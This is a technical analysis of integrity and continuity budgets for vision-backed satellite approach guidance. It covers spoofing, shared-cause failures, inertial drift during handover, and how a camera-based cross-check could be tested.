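*Integrity And Continuity Concepts of a Vision-Integrated Navigation System* (Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, 2025) addresses the integrity problem that such a combined filter creates. A system with SBAS might split its permitted risk of 2×10⁻⁷ equally between ordinary noise and satellite faults, 10⁻⁷ each. Adding vision faults as a third equal share reduces the satellite share to 6.7×10⁻⁸, so the satellite monitor has to be a third stricter even though the satellites haven't changed.

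Thys and colleagues avoid this by computing two positions in parallel. Main Navigation combines SBAS-corrected satellite data with an inertial unit and a barometric altimeter. Vision Navigation combines the camera with the same inertial unit and altimeter, and excludes satellite data. The aircraft follows Main Navigation until the system declares the satellite service lost, then switches to Vision Navigation. A vision error therefore can't affect an approach on which the satellites work.

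The design doesn't compare the satellite and camera positions while both are available, although it easily could. This matters for spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals. Jamming makes the signals disappear and triggers the switch to the camera position, but during successful spoofing the satellite service still appears healthy. The aircraft would follow the false position and leave a correct camera position unused. The crew would not know, because the system doesn't show which position is guiding the aircraft. An alert for disagreement seems worth adding, even if it somewhat reduces continuity.

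### The continuity figures

In this design, guidance stops only if the satellite service and the camera both fail. Thys and colleagues assume that weather hides the runway in one approach in 20, and they allow false alarms from the vision monitor in another 3%:

$$10^{-3}\times\left(5\times10^{-2}+3\times10^{-2}\right) = 8\times10^{-5}$$

With the camera, the satellite service may fail in one approach in 1,000, which is 12.5 times looser than the limit of 8×10⁻⁵ per approach it would have to meet on its own. The false-alarm limit is also loose. With one check per second over 150 seconds, the monitor may raise a false alarm in one check in 5,000.

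The weather term averages over conditions with very different risks. The risk of losing guidance is the full 10⁻³ in fog that blinds the camera, but 3×10⁻⁵ in clear weather. The backup is therefore weakest in poor visibility, when crews most need Category I guidance.

The tree, as the article describes it, also seems to omit a combination of failures. It handles equipment failures separately from failures outside the aircraft, and allows the camera equipment to fail in one approach in ten, for example through dirt or water on the lens. Pairing that with a loss of satellite signals gives

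$$10^{-3}\times10^{-1} = 10^{-4}$$

which equals the continuity risk permitted for the whole navigation system. Lowering the camera failure rate to one approach in 100 would reduce this term to 10⁻⁵. Thys and colleagues suggest carrying three cameras, which would help with random breakdowns but not with rain that wets all three lenses.

### The integrity figures

Nobody knows in advance which position will guide a particular approach, so Thys and colleagues give each one the full integrity budget:

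| Position in use | Noise | Faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Navigation | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁷ |
| Vision Navigation | 4×10⁻⁸ | 1.6×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁷ |

Giving Vision Navigation the same limit as Main Navigation is stricter than an average over all approaches would require, but it is the better choice because the average depends on how often vision guides the aircraft. If vision guides one approach in 1,000, a vision risk of 2×10⁻⁵ adds 2×10⁻⁸ to the average. At an airport where jamming is common, vision might guide one approach in ten, and the same system would then add 2×10⁻⁶.

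Dividing the vision fault share by the assumed fault rate of 1.6×10⁻⁴ per approach gives the permitted missed-detection probability of 10⁻³. (The table corrects the article's misprinted fault share.)

The noise share corresponds to about 5.5 standard deviations of a Gaussian error. If the whole share were allocated to height error, a 10 m alert limit would permit a standard deviation of 1.8 m. With four runway corners, 1 pixel of noise and a known attitude, the height standard deviation is 0.24 m at 1 km but 2.0 m at 5 km, so noise is a problem only at long range.

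A missed-detection probability of 10⁻³ is harder to achieve because it has to hold over the whole mixture of vision faults. If one fault in 100 mistakes a parallel runway for the intended one, which a residual test can't detect, the monitor misses at least 1% of faults, ten times the permitted share.

### Causes that both channels share

Thys and colleagues suggest using an outside position to narrow the image search. If that position comes from the satellites, a satellite error can also cause an error in the vision estimate. For example, if an aircraft is approaching the left-hand of two parallel runways 300 m apart and a spoofed satellite position places it 300 m too far left, the autopilot steers right and lines up with the right-hand runway. The vision system then looks for the left-hand runway where the false position predicts it, finds the right-hand one there, and computes the same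 false position from its corners, so the two channels agree.

A less precise source would avoid this. *A hybrid navigation control solution for autonomous approach and landing* (Öman Lundin, Kraïem and colleagues, 2026) combines vision with distance measuring equipment (DME), in which ground stations reply to radio pulses from the aircraft. Delays in the lower atmosphere cause nearly constant DME errors of tens of metres, small enough that the system can still tell these runways apart. Reflections can add several hundred metres of error, but usually for less than 30 seconds, so the system could wait for the reading to settle if the aircraft were still high enough.

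Vision and satellite guidance share runway coordinates, but comparing their position estimates can reveal some errors in those coordinates. If the published position of the whole runway is 15 m too far east, the computed approach path is also 15 m too far east. The satellite position is still correct, but the camera position is 15 m off, so a cross-check would reveal the error. Calibrating the camera to match the satellite position would hide this error. A database that swaps the records of two parallel runways is more dangerous, because satellite guidance leads the aircraft to the wrong runway and the camera detects a runway at the expected position.

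Both positions also depend on the same inertial unit. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, the probability of a failure during a 150-second approach is about 4×10⁻⁶, well within the Category I continuity limit. If 1% of those failures produced believable but wrong data, the risk would be 4×10⁻⁸, which is a fifth of the Category I integrity budget and 40 times the Category III budget. A Category III design would therefore need several inertial units so that their outputs could be compared.

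The handover from satellite to vision guidance creates another link between the systems, because the inertial unit must cover any gap. CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, reports that the image processing of the IMBALS project detected runways from almost 6 km in clear weather but gave accurate positions only within the last 3 km. At 70 m/s, an airliner covers 10.5 km in a 150-second approach. If the satellite service failed at the start, the inertial unit would have to guide the aircraft alone for about 107 seconds before vision became accurate. Over that time, a speed error of 0.1 m/s would produce a position error of 11 m, and a speed error of 0.5 m/s would produce one of 54 m, which exceeds the 40 m horizontal alert limit.

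Satellite data can keep the speed error small until the service fails. *GNSS-aided INS Integrity Concept* (Garcia Crespillo, Grosch and colleagues, 2014) analyses a design in which the satellite receiver resets the inertial position and velocity and passes on their protection levels. The inertial error bound then starts at the satellite bound and has to grow with time. But if jamming or spoofing corrupts the satellite data shortly before the system declares the service lost, the inertial solution carries the same error.

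Vision Navigation, as Thys and colleagues define it, avoids this by using no satellite data. But an inertial unit that drifts by one nautical mile per hour could be wrong by almost 4 km after a two-hour flight, which is too much to tell which runway the camera sees. A practical system would need some satellite data from before the outage. It could store a position from several minutes earlier and check it against DME, which would allow slightly more drift but reduce the risk of using corrupted data.

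### How a common cause outweighs the product

Suppose the satellite and camera channels each give dangerously wrong guidance in one approach in 10,000. If all failures are independent, both are wrong in one approach in 100 million. If a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's failures comes from a cause that affects both, then

$$P = (1-\beta)^2p^2 + \beta p$$

with $p = 10^{-4}$:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels wrong | Compared with Category I (2×10⁻⁷) | Compared with Category III (10⁻⁹) |
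|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0×10⁻⁸ | 5% | 10 times |
| 0.1% | 1.1×10⁻⁷ | 55% | 110 times |
| 1% | 1.0×10⁻⁶ | 5 times | 1,000 times |
| 10% | 1.0×10⁻⁵ | 50 times | 10,000 times |

If 1% of failures have a common cause, those failures account for 99% of the risk. Making the camera's independent failures ten times rarer would therefore reduce the total risk by less than 1%, while removing half of the common causes would nearly halve it.

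The difference is larger than the table shows, because a cross-check misses two wrong channels only if they agree. Two independent errors, each equally likely to lie anywhere within 100 m to either side, fall within 10 m of each other only about 10% of the time. When a spoofed position also guides the camera, the two errors agree every time.

Multiplying the probabilities looks safer in the continuity calculation, because jamming and fog are largely unrelated. But if a single event, such as a shared power failure, stopped both channels once in 10,000 approaches, that alone would exceed the 8×10⁻⁵ limit.

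### What remains for the network

When vision is a backup, satellite navigation can't help after the switch, so the network and its monitor must meet the full integrity requirement alone. Category III has a budget of 10⁻⁹, and if 80% of it again went to vision faults, the monitor could miss at most one fault in 200,000 at the assumed fault rate. That rate may be optimistic. If the network were wrong in one approach in 100, the monitor could miss at most one fault in about 60,000 for Category I and one in 12 million for Category III.

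A cross-check demands much less. The table gives the largest permitted probability that the camera fails to contradict a dangerously wrong position from the other channel, assuming no common cause. The approaches in brackets are the number that would demonstrate it with 95% confidence, without a failure:

| Other channel, and its risk per approach | Category I | Category III |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2×10⁻⁷ (15 million) | 10⁻⁹ (3 billion) |
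| Unaugmented satellites, 10⁻⁴ | 2×10⁻³ (1,500) | 10⁻⁵ (300,000) |
| SBAS, 2×10⁻⁷ | no further demand | 5×10⁻³ (600) |

The risk for unaugmented satellites assumes ten satellites, each with a prior fault probability of 10⁻⁵. A developer could test the camera cross-check without waiting for real satellite faults by flying ordinary approaches, adding artificial errors to the recorded satellite-derived positions and counting how often the cross-check misses them. A test of 600 or 1,500 approaches is realistic, which makes cross-checking the most promising role for a network whose failure rate nobody can prove to be tiny.

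The SBAS figure for Category III is too favourable, however, because it counts only errors larger than the alert limits for higher approaches. Just before touchdown, a height error of 5 m may already be dangerous. With a standard deviation of 1.5 m, the SBAS height is wrong by more than 5 m about once in 1,200 samples. The camera could be allowed to miss only about one in a million of these errors, unless another sensor, such as a radio altimeter, supplied the height above the runway.

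A cross-check also needs a camera that rarely raises false alarms. The backup design allows false alarms in 3% of approaches. If every alarm ended the approach, Category I would allow only 8×10⁻⁵ of approaches to be ended by all causes combined, which is 375 times less. The cross-check would also be unavailable when weather hides the runway, so C2Land's method suits automatic landings in clear weather better than landings in fog.

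Flying the number of approaches required in the table would demonstrate only the camera's own failure rate. The common-cause risk still has to stay below 2×10⁻⁷ for Category I and 10⁻⁹ for Category III, and demonstrating that by counting failures would again take millions or billions of approaches. A designer would instead have to find and remove each shared cause, for example by keeping satellite positions out of the image search and having the system read the painted runway number before it relies on the database.
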